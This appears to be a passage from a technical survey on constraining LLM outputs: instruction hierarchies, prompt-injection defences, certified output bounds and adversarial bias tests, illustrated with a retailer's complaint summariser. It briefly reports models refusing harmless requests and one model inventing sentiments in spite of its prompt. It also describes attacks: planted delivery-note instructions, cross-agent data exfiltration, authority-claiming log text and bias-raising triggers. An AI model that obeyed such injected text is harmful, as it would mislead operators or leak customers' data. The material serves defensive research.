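| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

A high score on single prompts is compatible with a wide range of scores on whole groups. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of items under each of ten wordings. It succeeds under all ten on 95% of items if the same 5% fail every time, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if failures are independent across wordings, and only 50% if no item fails under more than one wording.

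By the same reasoning, GPT-5 would score about 66% and Qwen3-0.6B 0.4% if failures were independent and every variant were as easy as the original. Both scored higher, so their failures cluster on certain items.

However, part of the drop reflects harder tasks rather than sensitivity to wording, since writing around 450 words is harder than writing at least 400. Rewording alone lowered performance the least. GPT-5 passed an original and all three of its rewordings in 90.4% of groups, and an original and all three of its distractors in 86.5%. The distractors come closest to the retailer's situation, where the instruction stays the same and the customer adds text around it. But none of these variants were designed to make the models fail, as an attacker's text would be.

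Dong and colleagues tried several remedies. A model's stated confidence that it would follow a prompt predicted its success hardly better than chance. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general instructions slightly lowered its reliability, while fine-tuning on prompts similar to the variants raised it. The most effective method was to generate several responses and use code to select one that met the constraints. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This result assumes a checker that recognises every correct response, which is realistic for counting words but not for detecting insults.

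### Obeying a rule at the answer's expense

IFEval checks whether a response follows the rule, not whether it answers the question well. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured how such rules affect answer quality. They gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions that call for detailed explanations, with and without a simple ban. The eight bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, bullet points and other list markers, the word "the", linking words such as "however", and two combinations of these. The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time.

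Language models then compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. Across two judges, the restricted answers scored 14% to 48% lower, depending on the model that wrote them. When GPT-4o judged all seven models, the drop ranged from 17% for Mistral-7B to 48% for Qwen-2.5-7B. It was 35% for Llama-3.3-70B and 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, so larger models did not necessarily lose less.

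Shorter answers can still be good, so the researchers also measured content. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted versions. Under the ban on bullet points, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. Ten human raters compared 960 pairs of answers from three of the models without knowing which were restricted, and rated the restricted ones 17% to 47% lower on comprehensiveness.

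The models could write fuller answers under the same bans. When Llama-3.1-8B answered freely and then rewrote its answer without the forbidden word or character, it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the ban applied from the start. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 13%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that a tuned model's brief answer is determined when it processes the ban, before it generates any text.

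They attribute the losses to instruction tuning, because base models showed only small and inconsistent losses. But the base models' scores had less room to fall, since the judge gave their unrestricted answers about 6 points out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. This lower starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned Qwen model's restricted answers scored below 5.

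Ordinary business rules had similar effects. An instruction to skip the opening pleasantries lowered comprehensiveness by 18% on Llama-3.1-8B and by 40% on Qwen-2.5-7B. An instruction to use cautious, legally safe language lowered it by about 26% on both models.

Most of the seven models are small or older, and a 40-word summary has less detail to lose than a long explanation. Still, a rule about tone could remove the one detail that matters in a complaint, and ordinary quality checks might miss the loss. Llama's answers showed a loss of only 3.5% when a judge scored them one at a time, but 23.4% when the same judge compared both versions. Before adding a rule, the retailer should therefore compare summaries written with and without it, side by side.

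### Ranking the sources of instructions

The prompt also contains text from customers and couriers, and that text may include instructions of its own. An instruction hierarchy tells the model whose instructions take priority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the idea in 2024, with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output, meaning text that a search engine, a database or another program returns. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, that version was based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and relied on language models as judges. OpenAI has since added a fourth level:

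system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool

OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. The retailer would be the developer, the customer would be the user, and a courier's delivery note would arrive as tool output. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a maths tutor that the developer has told not to give away answers. When the user asks for just the answer, the model should offer a hint instead.

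Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response lies in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If a customer asks for the order number to appear in the summary, a valid 40-word summary can include it, so the model can follow the request. If the customer asks for a long personal letter instead of a record, no response satisfies both parties, and the model should ignore the request.

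The formula describes what the model should do, but no software computes these sets, so the model has to learn to respect the markers that show who wrote each message.

### Training a model to respect the ranking

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between levels. Each training task works as follows:

1. The task supplies an instruction from a higher level, such as "answer only in JSON", an empty slot for a lower-level message, and a short program that checks the response.
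2. An attacking model without safety training fills the slot. It tries messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees which ones make it break the rule, and revises them within a fixed number of attempts.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and training reinforces those that obey the higher level.

The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a model that fails has probably prioritized the wrong instruction rather than lacked the skill. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model refused harmless requests much more often.

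| Measure (%) | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Unsafe responses with a safety policy in the prompt | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Tasks in which human attackers succeeded | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Developer obeyed over user | 83 | 95 |
| System obeyed over developer | 86 | 86 |
| Preferred over an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat | 71 | 66 |

The results from human attackers are the most convincing part of this evidence because the attackers could adapt. OpenAI paid 127 people, with a bonus for success, and they made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one. Adding a second copy of the trained model to check each response for violations lowered their success rate further, to 7.1%. The other safeguards helped less after this training, and some made the model less robust.

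The training did not change the figure for system over developer conflicts, and it made the model slightly less popular in ordinary chat. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate kept rising. The output check slowed this rise but did not stop it.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into a goal, such as summarising a paper, and constraints on how to do it, such as using three bullet points. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked conflicts between two goals.

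Chen and colleagues made 9,544 such conflicts out of simple text operations. In one, the system message says to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response applies the first operation to the second message, and code can compute it exactly. They trained two open models to prefer the correct response and tested them on four existing benchmarks with

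conflict resistance = score with a conflict / score without one

Training on these artificial puzzles alone raised average resistance by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, including on tasks with access controls and tool output. Adding the puzzles to part of NVIDIA's set raised resistance by 18.0 and 10.5 points more than training on that part alone. The training therefore carries over to quite different tasks, but the earlier data had substantial gaps. It is uncertain how much of the second gain comes from the new type of conflict, because the combined set was also two and a half times as large. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to their models.

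### How well the ranking holds

Developers' own results are of little use for comparing models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some, the user contradicted the system prompt, and in others, tool output contained a hidden instruction to change how the model carried out the user's request. The table shows how often the higher-ranking instruction prevailed, in percent. The last column covers only hidden instructions to change the format, language or wording of the answer.

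| Model | System over user | User over tool output | Format against tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 52.8 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 49.8 |

Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt about as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6 but was far easier to mislead through tool output, so a good result at one level does not carry over to another. Most models averaged above 96% on the same kinds of task when there was no conflict.

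A mask would protect the retailer's format, so attacks on content are more worrying. When tool output contained instructions to misreport the information the models had retrieved, they resisted only 45.4% of the time on average. A courier could attempt this kind of attack by writing in a delivery note that the summary must describe the parcel as undamaged. The models were much better at refusing unauthorised actions, such as closing other customers' support tickets (94.0%).

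Firmer wording helped, but not for every model. Adding an instruction to ignore attempts at overriding the rule raised average obedience to the system prompt from 78.3% to 93.2%. Also prescribing the exact refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, partly because the model then had to satisfy two requirements. A detailed warning about tool output raised Grok 4.20's resistance from 31.0% to 88.9%, but raised that of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

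The attacks in this benchmark come from fixed templates, so even Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score against tool output does not show that it would withstand an attacker who keeps adapting. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user messages over format, vocabulary and style. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user's, and for others the sender made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. Whether models treat safety rules the same way remains open. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) points out that earlier work on instruction hierarchies covers only text, so that work offers little assurance about instructions written in a photograph that a customer attaches.

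### Choosing between an instruction, a mask and a later check

The operator can go through its rules one at a time and ask two questions about each:

1. Can a grammar express the rule and still leave an honest answer for every input? If so, use a mask, and describe the rule in the prompt as well so that the model does not work against the mask.
2. If not, can a program, a classifier or a second model test the finished text? If so, give the instruction, check every output, and allow a small number of new attempts before passing the case to a person.

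If the answer to both is no, the operator has only the instruction to rely on. That is acceptable if the operator can tolerate the violation rate it measures under attack. Otherwise, it should change the task so that the rule is no longer needed, for instance by removing the field that makes the violation likely.

The condition about an honest answer matters because a required field can override an instruction. GPT-5.5, for example, kept inventing sentiments to fill a required field even though the prompt told it not to infer them. Speed is rarely a good reason to avoid a mask. Hu and Wu found one masking program up to six times slower than free generation, but Verma measured a modest slowdown in vLLM.

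For the retailer, the choices come out as follows:

| Rule | Main method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and sentiment labels | Mask | A grammar can list them, including "unclear" and "not_recorded" |
| At most 40 words | Instruction, then a word count | A mask could cut a sentence off in the middle |
| No insults | Instruction, then a classifier | Only the finished text shows whether a word is an insult |
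| No guess about ethnicity | No such field, an instruction, then a second model that compares summary and complaint | A check needs the complaint to tell a report from a guess |
| Plain, neutral tone | Instruction | An occasional lapse does little harm |

The second model in the fourth row reads the complaint, so a customer can write text to manipulate it too. The word count isn't vulnerable to this, and a classifier that sees only the summary is vulnerable only if the attacker can control the summary's wording. If a check relies on a model that reads the complaint, people should also review a random sample of the records the model approves.

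## Typed outputs and provable limits

Even a well-trained model remains exposed to the text of the complaints it reads, but an operator can limit what the model passes on. Suppose the retailer adds a second model, an assistant that receives each finished record and can issue refunds or write to customers. A customer could plant instructions for the assistant in a complaint, an attack known as prompt injection. If the assistant receives only the label "negative", the instructions cannot reach it, because the first model has no way to pass them on. If it also receives the summary, its prompt will include up to 40 words that the customer may have influenced.

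### How much a field can carry

A field with n permitted values carries at most log₂ n bits of information, since n values can tell at most n messages apart.

| Output | Permitted values | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three sentiment labels | 3 | 1.58 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.46 |
| Free text of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 |

The last row assumes the 95 printable ASCII characters, each carrying at most log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits. Two hundred characters is a little shorter than a typical 40-word summary. Real sentences carry far less information than this maximum, but an order to refund a customer fits in 30 characters.

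Without the summary, the retailer's new schema allows eight records, one for each of the four sentiment values and one for each of the four reasons for not recording a complaint. Eight possible records can carry 3 bits, so almost all of the record's capacity is in the summary.

An integer field can hold a lot of information if its range is not limited. An integer of 396 digits can carry as much information as the 200 characters, and a capable model might decode text hidden in it. Lists have the same problem, because ten labels carry ten times as much information as one. The operator should therefore set a range for every number and a maximum length for every list, both of which a mask can enforce.

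### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Operating systems have long confined risky code to processes with few powers, a technique called privilege separation. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison applied it to language models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools (functions that act on the outside world). A privileged model chooses the actions without seeing either the text or the quarantined model's answer, which it can only pass along by variable name.

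This is enough for a system that forwards summaries to a person. It fails when the right action depends on what the text says, as it does for refunds. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, therefore let four types of value through to the privileged model: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes or no, and a choice from a list that the developer has written. They built three agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) on this principle:

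- A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. It based its decision partly on the median scores.
- A calendar agent received a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails.
- A bug-fixing agent received the bug's category and the numbers of suspicious files and lines instead of the bug report. A quarantined judge, which had read the report, also chose between three repair plans and returned only the number of the best one.

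The table compares each agent with an unprotected version, in percent.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 → 22.4 | 31.7 → 0 |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0 → 91.0 | 63.0 → 0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 → 45.0 | 98.9 → 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, and each agent faced only one fixed attack text, so the tests mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. The figures for completed tasks are more informative. The first two agents lost no successes, because ratings and time slots fit the permitted types. The third agent lost a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of plain-language descriptions in repairing real bugs.

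*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a team at Microsoft that combines types with labels that record where data came from. Every piece of data carries a label for how trustworthy and confidential it is, and anything derived from it inherits the label. Ordinary code then refuses actions that the labels don't allow. The system hides untrusted text in variables, and a quarantined model can answer questions about it in a fixed schema.

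With suitable policies, the system stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Attacks succeeded when the policies were off, so the protection came from the code that checks actions. Costa and colleagues found that the extra machinery lowered usefulness by 6.3%, but they measured this with the policies off, so the figure leaves out useful actions that a policy would block. With the policies on, GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks in this system than in a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement.

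### Free text that slips back in

A system can protect each of its models and still let an instruction pass between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows this with agents that use CaMeL, a 2025 version of the two-model design. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any data. Untrusted text can fill in the program's variables but cannot add steps.

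In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applications to be sent to a colleague. One agent read the applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents followed their programs correctly, but the second pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

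To prevent this, the researchers gave each request between agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. Software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with the two channels. All the attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another in this way.

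On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two channels lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 and 0.85 points. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the experiment shows lower task success for that model without any added protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in large-scale tests.

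Storage can also reconnect the channels. The calendar agent in Jacob and colleagues' study copies a description from the other person's emails into the user's calendar without reading it. The agent reads that calendar when it schedules the next meeting, so an instruction in the description could reach the agent unless the text stays marked as untrusted in the calendar. The study did not test this.

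The retailer's summary could take the same route through the database. The safest arrangement is to show it to staff and never put it into the prompt of a model that can act. The assistant would instead receive a few typed fields:

- the sentiment, with four values
- the type of problem, from a list of 12
- the number of days the parcel was late, from 0 to 60
- the order concerned, given as its position in a list of the customer's last ten orders

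Together these allow 29,280 combinations, or just under 15 bits. The order list comes from the retailer's database, so a customer cannot use this field to name somebody else's order. As with the bug-fixing agent, the assistant does not receive any detail that has no field, so the list of problems needs an "other" entry that sends the complaint to a person.

If the assistant writes to customers, its own output needs the same scrutiny. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, uses code to check that the recipient of a message exactly matches one of a set of approved values, but it leaves the text of the message unconstrained. This check can stop a message from going to the wrong person, but it can't keep insults out of the text.

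### A wrong label is still valid

Types keep an attacker's words away from the assistant, but the attacker can still influence which label the assistant receives. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o-mini classify 200 cases from security logs, 120 of them malicious. In one attack, text in the log falsely claimed authority. This led the model to mark 15% of the malicious cases as benign when it had a carefully structured prompt, and 33% when it could answer only with one of two labels.

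Restricting the output therefore did not protect the label, and in this case made it easier to attack. The evidence for this harmful effect is thin because it comes from one small model and one of four attack strategies. A second strategy succeeded about equally often in both conditions (17% and 16%), and the other two never succeeded in either.

Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading values from their definition of prompt injection, so their rate of zero does not cover attacks that use such values. A competitor could still write hostile reviews to lower a product's scores, although the median limits the effect of any single review. CaMeL has the same gap, because untrusted data can determine which of the planned steps a program takes. Permissions don't close the gap either. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a system in which an agent can act only with a permission for that action,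 but acknowledges that injected text can lead the agent to misuse permissions it already has.

If the assistant refunds every customer whose label is "negative", a dishonest customer only needs to influence the sentiment field to get a refund, even though that field carries at most 2 bits. The bit limit restricts how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but not how harmful each one is. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

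Typed fields make this principle practical to check. If the assistant's code performs a fixed action α(v) for each value v, the worst result of a single record is

max over all permitted v of harm( α(v) )

The retailer cannot test every complaint an attacker might write, but it can check what would happen if each of eight records or 12 problem types arrived for the wrong customer. A wrong label that moves a complaint up the queue does little damage. A refund should also depend on facts the complaint cannot change, such as the courier's delivery scan. Refunds should have a limit per customer as well, because the formula covers only one record at a time.

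### Proofs about harmful prompts

For a typed field, the mask gives every unlisted value a probability of zero. Free text has no such guarantee, so researchers have looked for weaker ones they can prove.

An early approach was to certify a filter that reads the prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, a method for attacks that disguise a harmful prompt by adding a limited number of tokens. The method deletes tokens, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method erases, one of the versions is the original prompt, so the method rejects the disguised prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

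The main problem is the number of checks. Erasing up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks, but erasing up to three added anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes more than 166,000. Each check can also flag a harmless prompt by mistake, and the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the method erases more tokens. The proof does not cover harmful requests that the attacker rewords completely, or those that the filter misses even without added tokens. In the terms of Gârbacea and Mei's survey, the proof certifies a condition on the input rather than a constraint on the output.

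### Bounding the probability of leaving a domain

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) moved the guarantee to the output in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. Their example is a health service's chatbot that someone tries to use for advice on tax fraud. Their method, VALID, uses a second, much smaller language model called the guide, which is trained only on text within the chatbot's domain and never receives the user's prompt.

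Let p(y | c) be the main model's probability for response y to prompt c, g(y) the guide's probability for the same response, and N the number of tokens in y. VALID works as follows:

1. The main model writes a response y.
2. The software accepts it if log₂ [ p(y | c) / g(y) ] ≤ k · N, where k is a threshold that the operator chooses.
3. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times in total. If every attempt fails, the system abstains.

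For every possible prompt c, the resulting system then satisfies

Pr[ the system returns y | c ] ≤ 2^(kN) · T · g(y)

The software accepts y only if p(y | c) is at most 2^(kN) · g(y). Each attempt produces y with probability p(y | c), and there are at most T attempts, so the probability that the software outputs y is at most T · 2^(kN) · g(y). No prompt can raise this bound, because it doesn't contain c.

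The following example uses probabilities from an illustration by Emde and colleagues and adds k = 2, T = 1 and ten-token responses.

| | On-topic response | Off-topic response |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| log₂ of the ratio per token | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
| Bound on the system's probability | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

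The main model assigns both responses the same probability, but the guide assigns the second a low one. To get the off-topic response accepted, an attacker needs a prompt that lowers its probability under the main model to an average of at most 0.04 per token. The main model then has at most a 0.04¹⁰ chance of writing it, which is the bound in the table. The usual strategy of raising the probability of the forbidden answer leads to rejection.

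### What the guarantee costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B. The guide had 184 million parameters and took about two hours to train on eight high-end processors. The team used questions and answers on other subjects as examples of forbidden output.

With thresholds that rejected 10% of legitimate responses, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic responses in all three domains. In the medical domain, lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic response in the test set required rejecting 15% of legitimate ones. Much of that false rejection comes from requiring a provable bound, since the same comparison, used as an ordinary filter with k set for the best separation, rejected 99% of off-topic responses and only 1% of legitimate ones. Allowing five attempts roughly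 halved the false rejections for thresholds above 2 and made the bound only five times weaker.

The researchers also measured accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted an answer only if the main model chose correctly and the software accepted the reference explanation.

| Bound on each off-topic response in the test set | Accuracy on PubMedQA (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4 |
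| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7 |

The guide was trained on PubMedQA's own training data, which favours the method. On medical exam questions from another benchmark, accuracy was 37.1% with a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. A looser threshold gave 65%, so most of the loss came from rejections. Emde and colleagues explain that the exam questions differ from the guide's training text. An operator will probably face a similar problem when customers start asking about a new product.

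### What "certified" covers

The bound applies only to one exact response. Changing a single word produces another response with its own bound, and an attacker will usually be satisfied with any of these variants. Suppose that each position in the ten-token example could hold any of 25 off-topic tokens, and that the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. This allows 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, off-topic responses. Each has a bound of only 0.04¹⁰, but the bounds add up to (25 × 0.04)¹⁰ = 1, so together they don't limit the probability that the model produces one of these responses.

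Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this sum for a realistic set of forbidden responses, so they report the largest individual bound in a finite test set. Their example of how to use it is too optimistic. They suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for an operator that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response from the test set per year. At about 315 million requests a year, this bound limits each response to less than one expected appearance. For a set of 10,000 responses, however, it would allow up to about 3,150 appearances, although the true number could be far lower.

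The guarantee holds for every prompt, including those from an attacker who knows the method and both models, whereas erase-and-check covers only a limited number of added tokens. It does not prevent an attacker from tampering with the guide's training data. If the retailer trained a guide on past complaint summaries, a customer who had placed enough off-topic text in that data could raise g(y). The formula would still hold, but the bound would be useless. Repeated requests also increase the chance of a failure because the bound applies to each attempt separately.

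The proof also assumes that the software picks the response with probability p(y | c). If the retailer adds a format mask, steers the text or changes the temperature, the comparison must use the altered probabilities. As with steering, this requirement rules out most commercial models.

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so it cannot be used to check whether a response answers the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal answer. The same answer would also pass if someone asked how often to shower.

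A bound on off-topic text does not limit the probability of harmful text on the topic, which matters more when a wrong answer is dangerous. A medical chatbot that recommends ten times the correct dose stays within its domain, and the guide may assign that sentence almost as high a probability as the correct one. Emde and colleagues expect that their method often can't distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they don't claim that it aligns a model with human values.

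The retailer's two worst outcomes, insults and guesses about ethnicity, are both on topic. A guide trained on complaint summaries would treat a rude courier, an insult or a remark about someone's accent as normal content. VALID could make it harder to misuse the summary field for poems or tax advice, but a 40-word limit and human review of the summaries already leave little to gain from that. The retailer still depends on checks of the finished text to catch either outcome.

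## Social bias under adversarial input

Generated text is socially biased if it treats people unequally because of the group they belong to, or describes a group by its stereotype. The retailer's ban on guessing at ethnicity covers only part of this. A check of the finished text may catch a summary that calls a customer "probably foreign", but unequal treatment is harder to find. If a complaint signed by Andrew is labeled "negative" and the same complaint signed by Ahmed is labeled "neutral", each record looks acceptable on its own. The problem appears only when someone compares the two, so a filter that reads one record at a time cannot enforce equal treatment.

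For a complaint x, let x₁ and x₂ be two versions that differ only in the customer's name, and define

gap(x) = | Pr[ "negative" | x₁ ] − Pr[ "negative" | x₂ ] |

The average gap can be low even when some complaints have large gaps. If 98 complaints in 100 have no gap and the other two have a gap of 50 percentage points, the average is one point. Someone who wants the system to discriminate will send complaints like those two. If a study averages signed gaps instead of absolute ones, gaps in opposite directions also cancel, so a model that favours Andrew on late parcels and Ahmed on damaged ones may appear neutral.

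### A search that can raise or lower bias

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, adapted the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues to target particular groups. They measured regard, the impression a text gives of a person or group. Regard differs from sentiment because a sad text, such as a report that a man known for his kindness died alone, can still present its subject favorably.

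Let F(r, d) be the log-probability that the model gives to a set of example texts with regard r about group d when the trigger comes before the prompt. To turn the model against group 1 and in favour of group 2, the search maximises

F(negative, 1) + F(positive, 2) − F(positive, 1) − F(negative, 2)

To reduce bias, the same search maximises

F(neutral, 1) + F(positive, 1) + F(neutral, 2) + F(positive, 2) − F(negative, 1) − F(negative, 2)

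In tests on pairs of groups defined by gender, race and sexual orientation, the attack triggers could strengthen or reverse the existing bias of the small version of GPT-2. The mitigation triggers narrowed the difference in negative text between the two groups in every pair.

They then tested a mitigation trigger on DialoGPT, an early chatbot, by asking it questions about named people. They scored negative regard as −1 and positive regard as 1. Without the trigger, answers about people with typically Black names averaged 0.30, compared with 0.37 for typically White names. With the trigger, the averages rose to 0.53 and 0.52. For names that the trigger search had not used, the difference shrank from 0.08 to 0.02.

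Part of the improvement may have come from GPT-2 changing the subject, since one mitigation trigger led it to write about nature and photography whichever group the prompt mentioned. Such a trigger would be useless for summarizing a complaint. Sheng and colleagues didn't test whether a mitigation trigger still works when an attacker adds another trigger. *ROBBIE* (2023) describes a later version of the mitigation in which a classifier labels the model's own outputs as desirable or undesirable, and the search for triggers uses those labels.

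### Fair answers that turn biased

More recent studies ask whether a model that gives fair answers keeps giving them under pressure. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, started from three older collections of items about stereotypes and turned them into multiple-choice questions. The options include two stereotyped answers and "Not enough information", which is always correct. They built their test in three steps:

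1. They kept the questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly.
2. They added adversarial changes to each question and ran each version five times. They discarded a version if GPT-3.5 still answered correctly at least three times.
3. They kept one successful version of each question, balanced across three types of attack.

This left 3,145 questions. Some give the model a persona. Others add instructions that conflict with answering cautiously, such as a ban on the words the model would use to refuse. The rest introduce typos, substitute synonyms, or ask the model to choose between the two stereotyped answers even though "Not enough information" is still an option.

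If f(x) is the model's answer, y the correct one and A(x) the altered question, the attack success rate is

(number of questions with f(x) = y and f(A(x)) ≠ y) / (number of questions with f(x) = y)

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 original questions correctly, and 180 of those answers turn wrong under attack, the rate is 180/900, or 20%. The 100 questions the model got wrong from the start do not count, so an unfair model can have a low rate. The table gives percentages for five of the seven models.

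| Model | Correct, original question | Correct, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 78.4 | 14.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 46.5 | 42.0 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0 | 40.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6 | 36.5 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 29.2 | 8.2 | 81.0 |

Llama2-13B's attack success rate is nearly as low as GPT-4o's, but it answers fewer than half of the questions fairly even without an attack. Llama3-8B is fairer than Mistral-7B on the original questions but less fair under attack. Models also differ in which attacks work best on them. Instructions that compete with caution overturned 75% of Llama3-8B's correct answers but only 6% of GPT-4o's, while altered questions overturned 45% of Llama3-8B's and 25% of GPT-4o's.

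Jung and colleagues selected the attacks that had worked on GPT-3.5, so the rates compare models on difficult cases and do not measure how often an arbitrary attack succeeds. The models might rank differently on attacks selected against another model.

### Longer stories and harder attacks

A model can also become less fair without any hostile instruction. BBQ, a widely used bias test, pairs short texts with questions. For *Breaking the Benchmark*, Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025) took questions that the texts do not answer. A language model changed the groups in each text and expanded it into a longer, more realistic scenario. The researchers kept a scenario only if three other models agreed that it still did not answer the question. Eight models then answered the questions in their own words, and a judge model recorded whether they gave a definite answer.

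When the researchers both expanded the original text and reworded the question, the share of definite answers rose from 23.8% to 54.0% for gender, race, religion and nationality, and from 29.6% to 60.8% for the less-studied categories of age, disability, appearance and social class. Rewording the question alone raised these shares only to 26.6% and about 33%, so the longer text caused most of the increase. On the better-studied categories, Phi-4's share rose from 7.2% to 63.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 5.5% to 18.2%.

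Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues suspect that models have learned the format of the benchmark rather than fairness. Their results fit that explanation, but longer texts also contain more details that a model can mistake for evidence. Some may contain real evidence, since two human annotators agreed with the judges on only 71% to 89% of a sample. The study also counts every definite answer as a failure, whether or not it follows the stereotype. The failure still matters for the retailer, because complaints are often long and full of incidental detail.

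Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, do separate stereotyped answers from their opposites. Their collection, CLEAR-Bias, has 200 plain prompts and 4,200 adversarial versions, made with seven kinds of attack in three variants each. It covers seven kinds of bias and three combinations, such as gender with ethnicity. A judge model sorts each answer into one of four classes. If R is the share of refusals, D the share of balanced answers, S the share of stereotyped answers and S′ the share that reverse the stereotype, then

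- robustness = R + D
- fairness = 1 − | S − S′ |
- safety = (robustness + fairness) / 2

The researchers call a model safe on a kind of bias if it scores at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient, because a model that always picks a group, and picks the stereotyped one half the time, barely passes with a robustness of 0 and a fairness of 1.

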